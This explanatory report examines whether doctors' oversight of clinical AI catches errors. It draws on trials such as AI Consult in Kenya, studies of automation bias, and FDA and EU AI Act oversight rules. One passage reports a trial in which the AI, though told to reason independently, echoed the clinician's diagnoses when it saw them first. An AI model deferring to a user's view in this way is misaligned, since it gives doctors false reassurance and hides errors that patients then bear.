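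The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with AI Consult and 51 without it. They assigned officers rather than patients because an officer who learned something from the program would also apply that knowledge to the next patient. Between April and July 2025, 9,691 patients took part. Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, without knowing which group each patient was in. A panel of family doctors then decided which patients had suffered a treatment failure, such as returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or being harmed by a missed diagnosis.

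| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Tested for diabetes, of those flagged as at risk | 74 of 1,447 (5.1%) | 92 of 1,578 (5.8%) |
| Started treatment, of those newly diagnosed with high blood pressure | 23 of 132 (17.4%) | 36 of 153 (23.5%) |

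Before adjustment, treatment failure was slightly more common with AI Consult, but the odds were 23% lower after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers. The adjustment matters because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. The adjusted result is equivalent to 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer to 1 more.

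Experts reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating with AI Consult were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes this as better decision-making. Some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the decisions, though, because clinicians could copy the program's suggestions into them.

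AI Consult can help in individual cases. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and credits the program with helping her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. Njeri said that on any other day she would have missed it and the child would have gone home.

### How a better diagnosis can leave the outcome unchanged

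A correct diagnosis helps a patient only if it changes the treatment, the patient receives that treatment, and the patient would not have recovered anyway. Suppose AI corrects 60 wrong diagnoses in a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients. For 40 of them, the treatment stays the same, for example because both the wrong and the correct diagnosis are viruses treated with rest and fluids. Of the other 20, 10 can afford the new treatment and take it, but 8 of those 10 would have recovered within two weeks without it. The 60 corrections therefore prevent 2 treatment failures.

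If 20 in 1,000 patients would have a treatment failure without the program, using it lowers that number to 18. A trial would need more than 70,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting this difference. Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, so it could miss a smaller benefit.

Some of the benefit in Kenya may have been lost in testing and treatment. In both groups, only about one in 20 patients flagged as at risk of diabetes was tested for it, and most patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure did not start treatment. With AI Consult, officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients, compared with 79% without it.

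Officers often didn't follow the alerts' advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 of them as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered 716 of the officers' responses unjustified, including 214 of the 232 that ignored the advice and 487 of the 573 that followed part of it. Perhaps some officers accepted a suggested test but still prescribed the wrong drug.

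The experts rated 42 of the red alerts as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers rejected 17 of these, followed 16 partly and followed 9 fully. They therefore caught 40% of the bad advice if only outright rejection counts, and could have caught as much as 79% if everyone who followed part of the advice left out the harmful part. Officers also rejected 206 of the 918 sound alerts, or 22%, so they turned down far more good advice than bad in total, despite being more likely to reject bad advice. The review covered only red alerts, so it can't show how often the program gave a green signal to a mistaken diagnosis, an error that an officer would have even less reason to question.

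Two weeks is also too short to see most of the harm from untreated diabetes or high blood pressure. Agweyu and colleagues add that Penda already audits its clinicians, so the program might help more in clinics with weaker checks. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice, but had no role in the study.

### Why a team can do worse than the program alone

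The Kenyan trial didn't test the program making decisions alone. Liu and colleagues combined 52 studies of clinicians working with AI to compare these teams with clinicians alone and AI alone. According to the Hindustan Times article *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, clinicians did seven percentage points better with AI than without it, but fewer than half of the teams did better than both the clinician and the AI working separately.

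These two results are compatible. Suppose a doctor would correctly diagnose 70 of 100 patients and the program 85. Working with the program, the doctor corrects 5 of its 15 errors but wrongly overrules 13 of its 85 correct diagnoses. The team gets 77 right, which is 7 more than the doctor alone and 8 fewer than the program alone. If the doctor caught 60% of the program's errors instead of 33%, but still overruled 13 correct diagnoses, the team would get 81 right, still 4 fewer than the program. The team would do better than the program only if the doctor corrected more errors than they introduced.

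Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found a similar pattern with written cases. Physicians gained little from access to GPT-4, although its answers were better than their own. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports scores of 76% for physicians with GPT-4, 74% for those without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

Language models have improved since then, but *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still describes the evidence as preliminary and very uncertain, and found that human–AI teams did not always outperform the AI alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviews 140 studies and reports that most measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes. A seven-point gain in accuracy could therefore prevent much less harm than its size suggests.

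### MIRA's score on 311 simulated records

The strongest argument for leaving the doctor out comes from programs that work through a whole case. TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) describes one such program, which gathers information, orders tests and prepares decisions about diagnosis and treatment in a simulated hospital record system. In a study published in *Nature*, MIRA diagnosed 87.8% of 311 cases correctly, while physicians diagnosed 78.1% correctly.

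The Next Web's *Two AIs just matched or beat doctors on diagnosis* points out that the patients were simulated and the information was all text. A doctor in an emergency department can see that a patient is pale or press on the abdomen to find where it hurts, but loses this advantage in a text simulation. The cases came from real hospital records, which contain only what somebody asked, measured and wrote down. If nobody asked the original patient about a recent trip abroad, the record can't answer that question in the simulation.

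Real patients also refuse tests, change their account or get worse while they wait. The cases covered only eight diagnoses, whereas a doctor on duty must consider many more. No one received treatment based on MIRA's advice, so we can't tell from the score whether its 38 or so errors would have done more harm than the doctors' 68. A program that confused mild conditions with each other would be safer than one that made half as many errors but sent people home with appendicitis.

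The same issue of *Nature* included a study of Google's AMIE, a program that talks with the patient. Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* reports that AMIE did as well as or better than 21 primary care physicians on several measures of treatment and testing, across 100 scenarios with multiple visits. The study tested more of a doctor's work than a single diagnosis does, but without real patients. The results make a good case for testing these programs in clinics, but they don't show that a clinic could safely use one without a doctor.

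### What happens when the advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a recent experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

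Physicians who received recommendations without inserted errors chose the right leading diagnosis 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those who received errors in three of their six cases. If the second group matched the first group's accuracy on its three error-free cases, it was right about 62% of the time on the other three.

That would also be the share of errors caught if everyone had read the advice, but NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If those who didn't were right 90.5% of the time, those who saw the wrong advice were right about half the time. This rough estimate suggests that participants missed many errors even after 20 hours of training. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

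*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that, in an earlier simulated study, incorrect AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were on their own. People were also more likely to defer to a program when its answer was hard to verify. This fits ISO's warning that clinicians are likely to accept a wrong result if it is plausible.

### How routine use could lower the catch rate

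Relying on AI may also weaken the skill a doctor needs to catch its errors. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Sánchez describes a study in which doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before they began using it routinely, and in only 22.4% of those done without it afterwards.

That is a fall of about a fifth, but the study compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors, so the patients or the doctors' workload might also have changed. Sánchez treats the result as a reason to investigate, not as proof that AI caused the loss.

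Doctors may still find more adenomas overall while the program is running. In a randomised trial that Sánchez also describes, AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Lost skill does harm when the program misses something or is unavailable. If a program misses 10 growths, doctors who used to find 4 of them would find about 3 after their skill fell by a fifth. If the program were out of order for a week, the same loss would affect every growth they looked for that week.

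The catch rate can fall without an increase in harm. If a better program makes 5 errors per 1,000 cases instead of 10, and the catch rate falls from 50% to 20%, the number of uncaught errors falls from 5 to 4. But the doctors now catch only 1 error per 1,000 cases instead of 5, so a hospital that still cited their review as its main safeguard would be overstating how much protection it provides.

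### Designs that might catch more errors

Xu and colleagues recommended that doctors record their own diagnosis before they see the program's, which gives them something to compare it with. The program's answer also has to be independent of the doctor's. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* describes a trial in which the AI sometimes answered after seeing the clinician's view. Although the AI was instructed to reason independently, in a sample of 58 cases its answer included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% when it answered first.

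An AI system that copies the doctor's diagnosis gives false reassurance. Suppose the doctor is wrong in 20 of 100 cases, and an independent system would give a different diagnosis in 15 of those. Each difference would give the doctor a reason to look again, but a system that repeats the doctor's diagnosis provides none of these 15 warnings. It would be better for the doctor to write down a diagnosis without entering it into the AI system, and for the screen to show both answers afterwards.

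This order may not be best for every task. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that in Liu and colleagues' 52 studies, teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other. Recording a judgement first can fit either finding, as long as the doctor then re-examines the evidence instead of just choosing between their own diagnosis and the model's.

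A clinic can also require doctors to consider why a program's diagnosis might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people who had to do this relied less on wrong advice than people given an ordinary explanation. However, the most effective methods were often the ones people found most frustrating. A clinic could use them only for decisions that are hard to reverse, since doctors who have to write a counterargument for every minor complaint will soon write the same one each time.

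*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports the clearest result, from a trial that warned doctors about particular cases. In the trial, 72 physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six written cases, and the advice on three of them contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and each recommendation came with a traffic light and ratings by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

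That is a useful gain from a simple addition, although the study is a preprint and its overall score doesn't separate errors caught from good advice accepted. The method also depends on the other models detecting the error. They may easily detect a mistake that a researcher has inserted, but they may make the same natural mistakes as the first model because language models are trained on much of the same text. The traffic light would then be green even though the advice was wrong.

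A program can also withhold its advice when it is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that withholding advice reduced the harm from automation bias but increased false negatives, meaning that doctors missed more cases of disease. They might have taken the lack of advice as a sign that nothing was wrong. For a severe disease, the harm from missed cases could outweigh the benefit even if overall accuracy improved.

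Showing rival diagnoses could help by giving the doctor alternatives to check, especially if each comes with the finding that would rule it out. The nearest test, a trial described by RheumNow, concerned treatments. Physicians saw one to four alternatives to a patient's current treatment, and the results challenged an older claim that extra choices make doctors stick with the existing plan. This suggests that a short list need not overwhelm doctors, but it doesn't show that they would catch more wrong diagnoses.

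### When the doctor and the program disagree

Even a doctor who detects an error may not act on it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a specialist who examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and judges a lump to be a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags the lump as highly suspicious for cancer. If the doctor accepts the warning, the patient may have a needless biopsy or further treatment. If the doctor overrides it, they must justify the decision, and they may be liable for a late diagnosis if the tool was right.

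Suppose a program warns that 100 lumps may be cancer, the doctor thinks all of them are benign, and 5 turn out to be cancer. If the doctor overrides every warning, those 5 patients are diagnosed late. If the doctor accepts every warning, they are diagnosed earlier, but the other 95 have a biopsy they didn't need. Biopsying all 100 is worthwhile only if avoiding one late diagnosis justifies 19 needless biopsies, and doctors and patients could reasonably disagree about whether it does.

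The doctor's own risks are less balanced. A patient whose cancer was dismissed can point to a written warning that the doctor ignored, while a patient who has a needless biopsy gets good news and is unlikely to complain. A doctor worried about being sued may therefore order all 100 biopsies. The catch rate for the 95 false alarms is then zero, even though the doctor recognised them, because none of those patients avoided the procedure. The doctor had the ability and time to catch the errors and the authority to reject them, but using that authority was too risky.

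If instead the doctor suspected cancer and the program reported a cyst, fear of liability would again favour a biopsy. Such biopsies protect some patients from a late diagnosis but put others through an unnecessary procedure. Language models may also encourage more procedures. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) cites earlier research in which they recommended more tests and referrals than the treating physicians did.

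The nine primary care physicians in that study filtered the AI's advice. One rejected a recommendation to start thyroid hormone without a second test to confirm that the patient needed it. But they worked on written scenarios, so rejecting bad advice couldn't expose them to a lawsuit.

For the lump, it would be most useful to know how often past disagreements like this one turned out to involve cancer. A heat map could show the doctor which parts of the scan influenced the program's result, but not whether that rate is 5 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. A hospital could record these outcomes and use them to agree on a rule in advance, such as repeating the scan after a few months or asking another specialist. The doctor would then have options besides accepting the program's result or overruling it alone.

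Toro-Tobon objects more generally that putting a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who are already short of time and attention. The objection is strong when nobody has measured how often doctors catch the model's errors. Making doctors responsible for the result doesn't give them the evidence they need to detect an error.

### Who should decide the treatment

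Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, two American physicians, argue that doctors should remain accountable for treatment even if AI becomes better at diagnosis. They think a choice of treatment often has no single correct answer, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). Two patients with the same cancer may reasonably choose differently if one wants to live as long as possible and the other wants to avoid months in hospital. Trials of a treatment may also have excluded people with the patient's other illnesses.

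Parsons and Rodman therefore want someone to take responsibility for the risk of departing from standard advice. They think a clinician who will answer for the result, and expects to see the patient again, weighs the options differently from a program that faces no consequences. They add that the clinician is really taking responsibility only if they still reason about the decision, so a doctor who signs whatever the program proposes wouldn't meet their standard.

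By contrast, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues argue in *JAMA* that physician supervision may sometimes make care less accurate, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). They cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which combining people with a model improved results when the people were better than the model, but made them worse when the model was better. They expect AI to do some clinical work autonomously by 2030, except in radiology, where AI alone hasn't reliably beaten physicians.

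Their evidence comes almost entirely from written cases and simulations, and two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care. The Kenyan trial is also a reason not to assume that better diagnoses will lead to better outcomes. Still, it doesn't follow from Parsons and Rodman's argument that a doctor should approve every step, because a patient can choose the aim of treatment with a doctor and leave some of the calculations to a program.

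UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in 2025, gives insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. Hindustan Times reports that clinicians set the targets and limits, and that the program may withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help. The doctor makes the decisions that depend on the patient's circumstances, and the program makes the repeated adjustments that would otherwise require many appointments.

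Limited autonomy makes sense for insulin dosing because blood sugar readings can reveal a bad dose before the patient receives many more, and a dose limit reduces the harm one error can do. It would make much less sense for deciding whether to remove a thyroid, because the removal is irreversible. The insulin limits still need testing, since a dose that is safe for most patients could be dangerous for someone who has stopped eating.

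Researchers could test whether a doctor's approval adds anything by randomly assigning patients to receive doses directly from the program or only after a doctor approves them. They could compare how often blood sugar became dangerously high or low, and how long patients waited for a needed change. Every patient would provide blood sugar readings, whereas about 98% of the patients in Kenya had no treatment failure to count.

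## How United States and European Union law set the required oversight

In the United States, whether a program needs government review can depend on whether a doctor can check its advice. European Union law starts from how serious the harm from a wrong decision could be, then requires that a person be able to oversee the system. Both sets of rules are binding, unlike Singapore's voluntary framework.

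### Four conditions for escaping device regulation

The 21st Century Cures Act, which Congress passed in 2016, excludes some software from the legal definition of a medical device. Software that advises health professionals is excluded if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a laboratory test or sensor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
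3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose is to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on them.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January, sets out how the agency interprets these conditions. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows developers which software the agency intends to regulate. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that software that meets the conditions is exempt from regulation as a medical device. A company can therefore sell it to doctors without first showing the FDA how often it is wrong.

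The four conditions do not include the severity or probability of harm. A program that ranks chemotherapy drugs for a patient's cancer can be exempt, while one that diagnoses a sinus infection from the sound of a cough is a device. The wrong chemotherapy would usually do far more harm than a missed sinus infection.

After giving notice and allowing time for comments, the US health secretary can remove the exemption from a type of software that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. Until that happens, a developer can claim the exemption without estimating the risk.

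### Why software that reads images stays regulated

Any program that analyses a medical image fails the first condition, however well its results are explained. The FDA counts X-rays, scans, pathology slides and photographs of skin as medical images. An ordinary photograph also counts if software analyses it for a medical purpose.

The same condition covers patterns, which the agency defines as repeated measurements from a sensor or similar system. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. The agency accepts that the two lie on a continuum. It treats five successive intervals between heartbeats as a pattern, so software that uses them to look for an irregular rhythm is a device.

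The agency's main reason is that Congress left such products under the rules that had applied to them for years. A practical argument for the distinction is that mistakes can be easier to find when a program uses a written record, because the doctor can often check its inputs with the patient, for example by asking whether they smoke. To find a mistake in a program's reading of a scan, the doctor may have to read the whole scan again.

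But the type of input is only a rough guide to how easily a doctor can check the output. A doctor may need only seconds to verify a bleed marked on a head scan, yet the program that marked it counts as a medical device. A program that weighs hundreds of medical record entries could be exempt, even though checking them all would take much longer.

### When a program offers only one answer

Under the third condition, FDA accepts a list of possible diagnoses or treatments, even a ranked one. A single specific diagnosis or instruction fails the condition because FDA treats it as a directive. However, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A program may therefore present one diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable, as long as a professional reviews and finalises it.

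The FDA's exception depends on the program being right about the alternatives. Suppose it gives 1,000 patients a single diagnosis and has wrongly ruled out another disease in 50 of them. Those 50 fall outside the exception, but their doctors see the same kind of screen as the other patients' doctors. A ranked list might have included the right disease. Showing a single diagnosis spares doctors from reading pointless alternatives in 950 cases but removes a useful prompt in the other 50.

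The third condition also limits the exemption to software that advises health professionals. Software that advises patients or their carers remains a device, so a program that tells patients how much insulin to take can't use the exemption.

### What a doctor must be able to review

The fourth condition comes closest to requiring an explanation. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling include:

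- what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients
- which inputs it needs, why they matter and how good the data must be
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested it, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies
- relevant facts about the particular patient, including any missing or unexpected data.

The agency also wants the most important information to come first so the doctor isn't overloaded. It does not require an interpretable model, so a developer can use a complex or secret algorithm if the doctor gets enough information to judge the advice. The list therefore combines the program's track record with evidence about the particular patient.

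A doctor may be able to review the evidence behind a program's recommendation but not do so. In one of the FDA's examples, a program that ranks cancer drugs must identify the full reports of the clinical studies behind its ranking. If there are 12 reports and each takes 20 minutes to read, reading them all takes four hours. A doctor might do that once, when first using the program, but not for every patient.

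Software for urgent decisions cannot qualify for the exemption. FDA says that a professional making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for the advice, and that time pressure increases automation bias. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is therefore a device. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts can be exempt, but it is a device if it predicts an attack in the next 24 hours. FDA also considers how automated the software is, but does not say how much automation would rule out the exemption.

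According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA moved the time limit from the third condition to the fourth in 2026 without defining "time-critical". The term seems to refer to the urgency of the patient's condition, not to how busy the doctor is. A doctor with ten minutes for each patient may have little chance to study a program's validation data, even when the disease could wait a month. In its examples of exempt software, the FDA simply states that the professional is "expected to have sufficient time and training".

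### One mammogram program and four conditions

The FDA gives the example of a program that suggests what to do after a woman's yearly mammogram. The program uses her medical record and the radiologist's written report to give a health professional a list of options.

| Condition | Does the program meet it? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | Yes, it uses the written report | Reading the mammogram itself |
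| Medical information | Yes, it uses the report and the medical record | Adding data whose relevance to patient care has no accepted support |
| Recommendations to a professional | Yes, it lists options | Sending the list to the woman instead |
| Reviewable basis | No | Disclosing the missing information |

The program fails only the fourth condition. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, and the decision isn't urgent. But the doctor can't tell which facts the program took from the record or which most influenced the list. The doctor also doesn't learn whether the developers kept the training and test data separate, or how many of the women had dense breasts, and so can't judge whether the results apply to this patient.

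If the developer supplied this information, the program could become exempt without changing its calculations. It would make the same errors, but the doctor would have a better chance of noticing them. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 lists omit a biopsy that the woman needs. The program would be exempt whether doctors noticed 18 of those omissions or only 2. FDA says developers may need to test usability "in some cases", but does not specify which cases or how many errors doctors should catch.

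If the program analyzed the mammogram itself, it would be a device even if it clearly marked every suspicious spot. The manufacturer would have to meet the FDA's requirements for that type of device, which can include clinical evidence. The FDA reviewed IDx-DR in this way before clinics could use it without a specialist.

### European device classes depend on severity

The European Union's 2017 medical device regulation sorts devices into four classes, with stricter assessment for higher classes. Rule 11 classifies diagnostic software by the harm that a decision based on its information may cause. The regulation has no general exemption for software whose advice a doctor can review.

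| Class | What the decision may cause | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| III | Death or an irreversible decline in health | Software that diagnoses an acute stroke |
| IIb | A serious decline in health, or surgery | Software that reads screening mammograms |
| IIa | Less serious harm | Software that helps a doctor diagnose a mild rash |

A separate part of the rule covers software that monitors the body, and other medical software is in class I. The phrase "may cause" doesn't set a minimum probability. As worded, the rule puts a program whose errors lead to a death once in a million uses in the same class as one whose errors do so once in a thousand. Probability matters later, when the manufacturer has to reduce the risks and show that the benefits outweigh the remaining ones.

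The mammogram reader's class is debatable. A missed breast cancer can kill, so a literal reading would put the software in class III. But under the EU's official guidance, the class also depends on how critical the patient's situation is and how much the software's information contributes to the decision. Software that diagnoses a serious condition is then in class IIb unless the situation is critical. Breast screening software probably belongs in class IIb, because a woman who is called back has further tests before treatment, and a delay of a few days rarely changes the outcome. The argument is weaker for software that clears women on its own, as Vara's certified product can, because nobody looks at those images again until the next screening.

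Under the guidance, software that makes a diagnosis in a critical situation is in class III, but software that only guides the doctor's next step is in class IIb. A company could therefore get the lower class by stating that the doctor makes the diagnosis, even if doctors nearly always accept the software's suggestions. Lowering the class because of the doctor's assumed role is the same circular reasoning as in Singapore's food shop example, where the customer's freedom to refuse made the harm seem less severe.

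### How a medical device becomes high-risk AI

The EU's 2024 AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, almost exactly as ISO does. Its strictest duties for AI that may legally be sold apply to "high-risk" systems. A company determines whether its system is high-risk by checking whether it falls into one of two groups, not by multiplying probability by severity.

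The first group of high-risk systems covers regulated products. An AI system is in this group if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the product before sale. Medical devices in classes IIa, IIb and III normally need this assessment. Rule 11 sets the class of diagnostic programs, so it indirectly determines which of them are high-risk under the AI Act, and nearly all are.

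The second group covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. It includes certain systems for managing road traffic and sending ambulances. A listed system can fall outside the category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only prepares material for a person's decision. The developer makes that judgement and must document it before selling the system.

The severity and probability of harm also guide changes to the list. Before adding a use, the European Commission must consider how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect, whether anyone could reverse it and whether a person could override the system. These are much the same factors as in PDPC's footnote. The lawmaker uses them to decide what to regulate, and the developer then has to comply.

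### What Article 14 requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the setting. The developer can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

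- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

Hospitals have a separate duty under Article 26. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the amended text, states that they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

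Article 14 covers two of the three things a human check needs. Its duties on understanding and interpretation cover detection, and the power to reject an output covers authority. It doesn't mention the third, time. A hospital could argue that it complies if a trained radiologist can override the software, even with only ten seconds for each image. A regulator could reply that such oversight isn't effective, but the Act sets no minimum time per image or maximum number of cases that would settle the dispute.

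Complying with the duty concerning automation bias is also easier than reducing the bias. A developer can put a warning in the manual and a hospital can add an hour of training, but the physicians in Pakistan missed many of ChatGPT's errors even after 20 hours of training.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a doctor to approve every diagnosis. It requires a fixed number of human checks only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from such a system before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. For a cancer diagnosis, one person may be enough, and a program that works alone may also be lawful if somebody supervises it in another way. This flexibility makes sense where the evidence shows that a doctor's review adds little, but the Act leaves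 the developer to provide that evidence.

### Route apps, traffic control and ambulances

Consumer navigation is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The nearest entry, according to Addleshaw Goddard, covers safety components used to manage and operate critical infrastructure, including road traffic. An example might be a system that detects a stopped car in a tunnel and closes the lane behind it. Another entry covers systems that assess emergency calls, send out emergency services or decide who gets help first.

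All three systems can kill, but they differ in the role the developer intends for them. Traffic control protects everyone on a road, and those drivers can't see or reject its calculations. Emergency dispatch decides whether a sick person gets help in time, and that person has no say. A consumer app advises a driver, who can ignore the advice, so the law in effect treats the driver as the safeguard. That is reasonable for most wrong turns, but it did little to protect Philip Paxson, who was driving on a dark road in the rain.

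The same route calculation can therefore be high-risk in one use and not in another. If a road authority uses it to direct traffic away from flooded bridges, it is probably a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injury. If an ambulance service uses it to decide which crew to send, it is part of emergency dispatch. An ambulance service that adapted a consumer program for dispatch could take on the developer's legal duties, because it would have changed the program's intended use.

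The July 2026 amendment to the Act narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Systems used solely for convenience, user assistance or better performance no longer count if those functions are unrelated to safety. A system still counts if its failure would endanger people. Freshfields gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance more efficient, which may be a safety component if a fault could release carbon monoxide. By the same reasoning, a program that a traffic control centre uses only to reduce congestion might count if a fault could send cars into a closed tunnel.

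A wrong route from a phone app can also endanger people, but the app isn't part of a system for managing road traffic, at least in the usual sense of those words. One could argue that some apps are, because an app that guides much of a city's traffic affects the roads as much as some control centres do. The European Commission published draft guidelines on these categories for comment in May 2026, with examples it describes as not exhaustive.

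Navigation built into a car falls under vehicle law, and most of the AI Act doesn't apply to it directly. In the United States, the FDA's four conditions cover only medical software. A claim such as the Paxson family's relies on general negligence law, which courts apply after someone has been hurt.

### The dates after the July 2026 amendment

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, postponed the duties for high-risk AI. For listed uses, including emergency dispatch and road traffic management, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in regulated products, including medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

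The amendment moved machinery to a part of the Act where most of the Act's duties don't apply directly, but medical devices remain fully covered. It also lets the Commission limit certain duties, including those in Article 14, where product law already gives at least equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. Device law already requires manufacturers to reduce user errors, but it has no equally detailed duty of human oversight, so removing Article 14 altogether would be hard to justify.

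A diagnostic program already on sale when the duties begin has to meet them only if its design changes significantly after that date. For example, a company that starts selling a mammogram reader in July 2028 can keep selling the same design to private clinics without complying with Article 14. But systems intended for public authorities, which may include those for some public hospitals, have to comply by 2 August 2030.

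This avoids forcing hospitals to switch off equipment that works. But it could also discourage a company from redesigning a confusing screen if the redesign would make all the duties apply.

The Act already requires companies and hospitals to support staff who work with AI in learning about it, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. The original version required them to ensure that these staff understood AI sufficiently. Until August 2028, the Act therefore does little to ensure that a radiologist can recognise an AI system's mistakes, though device law and professional rules still apply.

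### Who can demand an explanation

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on the output of a listed high-risk AI system. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain what part the AI played and the main elements of the decision.

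The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers only the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. Most diagnostic AI is high-risk because it is a medical device rather than because it is listed in Annex III, so the right does not cover it.

| System | High-risk under the Act? | Article 14 applies from | Right to an explanation under Article 86? |
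|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram reader | Yes, as a medical device | 2 August 2028 | No |
| Emergency dispatch | Yes, as a listed use | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| Safety component in road traffic management | Yes, as a listed use | 2 December 2027 | No |
| Consumer route app | No | Does not apply | No |

A patient whom emergency triage software placed at the back of the queue could therefore demand an explanation, because such software is on the list. Software that reads mammograms is not, so a woman whose cancer it missed would have no such right, although she may have been harmed just as much. She might still get answers through her medical records or national patients' rights law.

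The amendment didn't postpone Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right it grants covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful that anyone could successfully use the right before then.

Such an explanation comes too late to prevent the harm. It can help a patient decide whether to complain or ask for a second opinion, and repeated complaints might reveal a fault that affects many people.

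### How a doctor's signature can weaken a patient's rights

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. There are exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, but even then they can usually give their own view, contest the decision and demand that a human step in.

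These rules are stricter for health data. A decision based solely on automated processing of such data needs suitable safeguards and either the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A screening programme that let software alone give women the all-clear would probably need their consent or such a law, if an all-clear counts as a decision that significantly affects them. It seems likely to count, since a wrong all-clear can delay cancer treatment.

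Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it protects a woman if the software clears her without a doctor. If a doctor glances at the image and signs the result, the hospital can argue that a person made the decision and that the article doesn't apply. The doctor may catch almost none of the software's errors, so the woman could lose legal rights without becoming any safer. A hospital that wants to avoid the stricter rules has a reason to add a signature, whether or not it helps patients.

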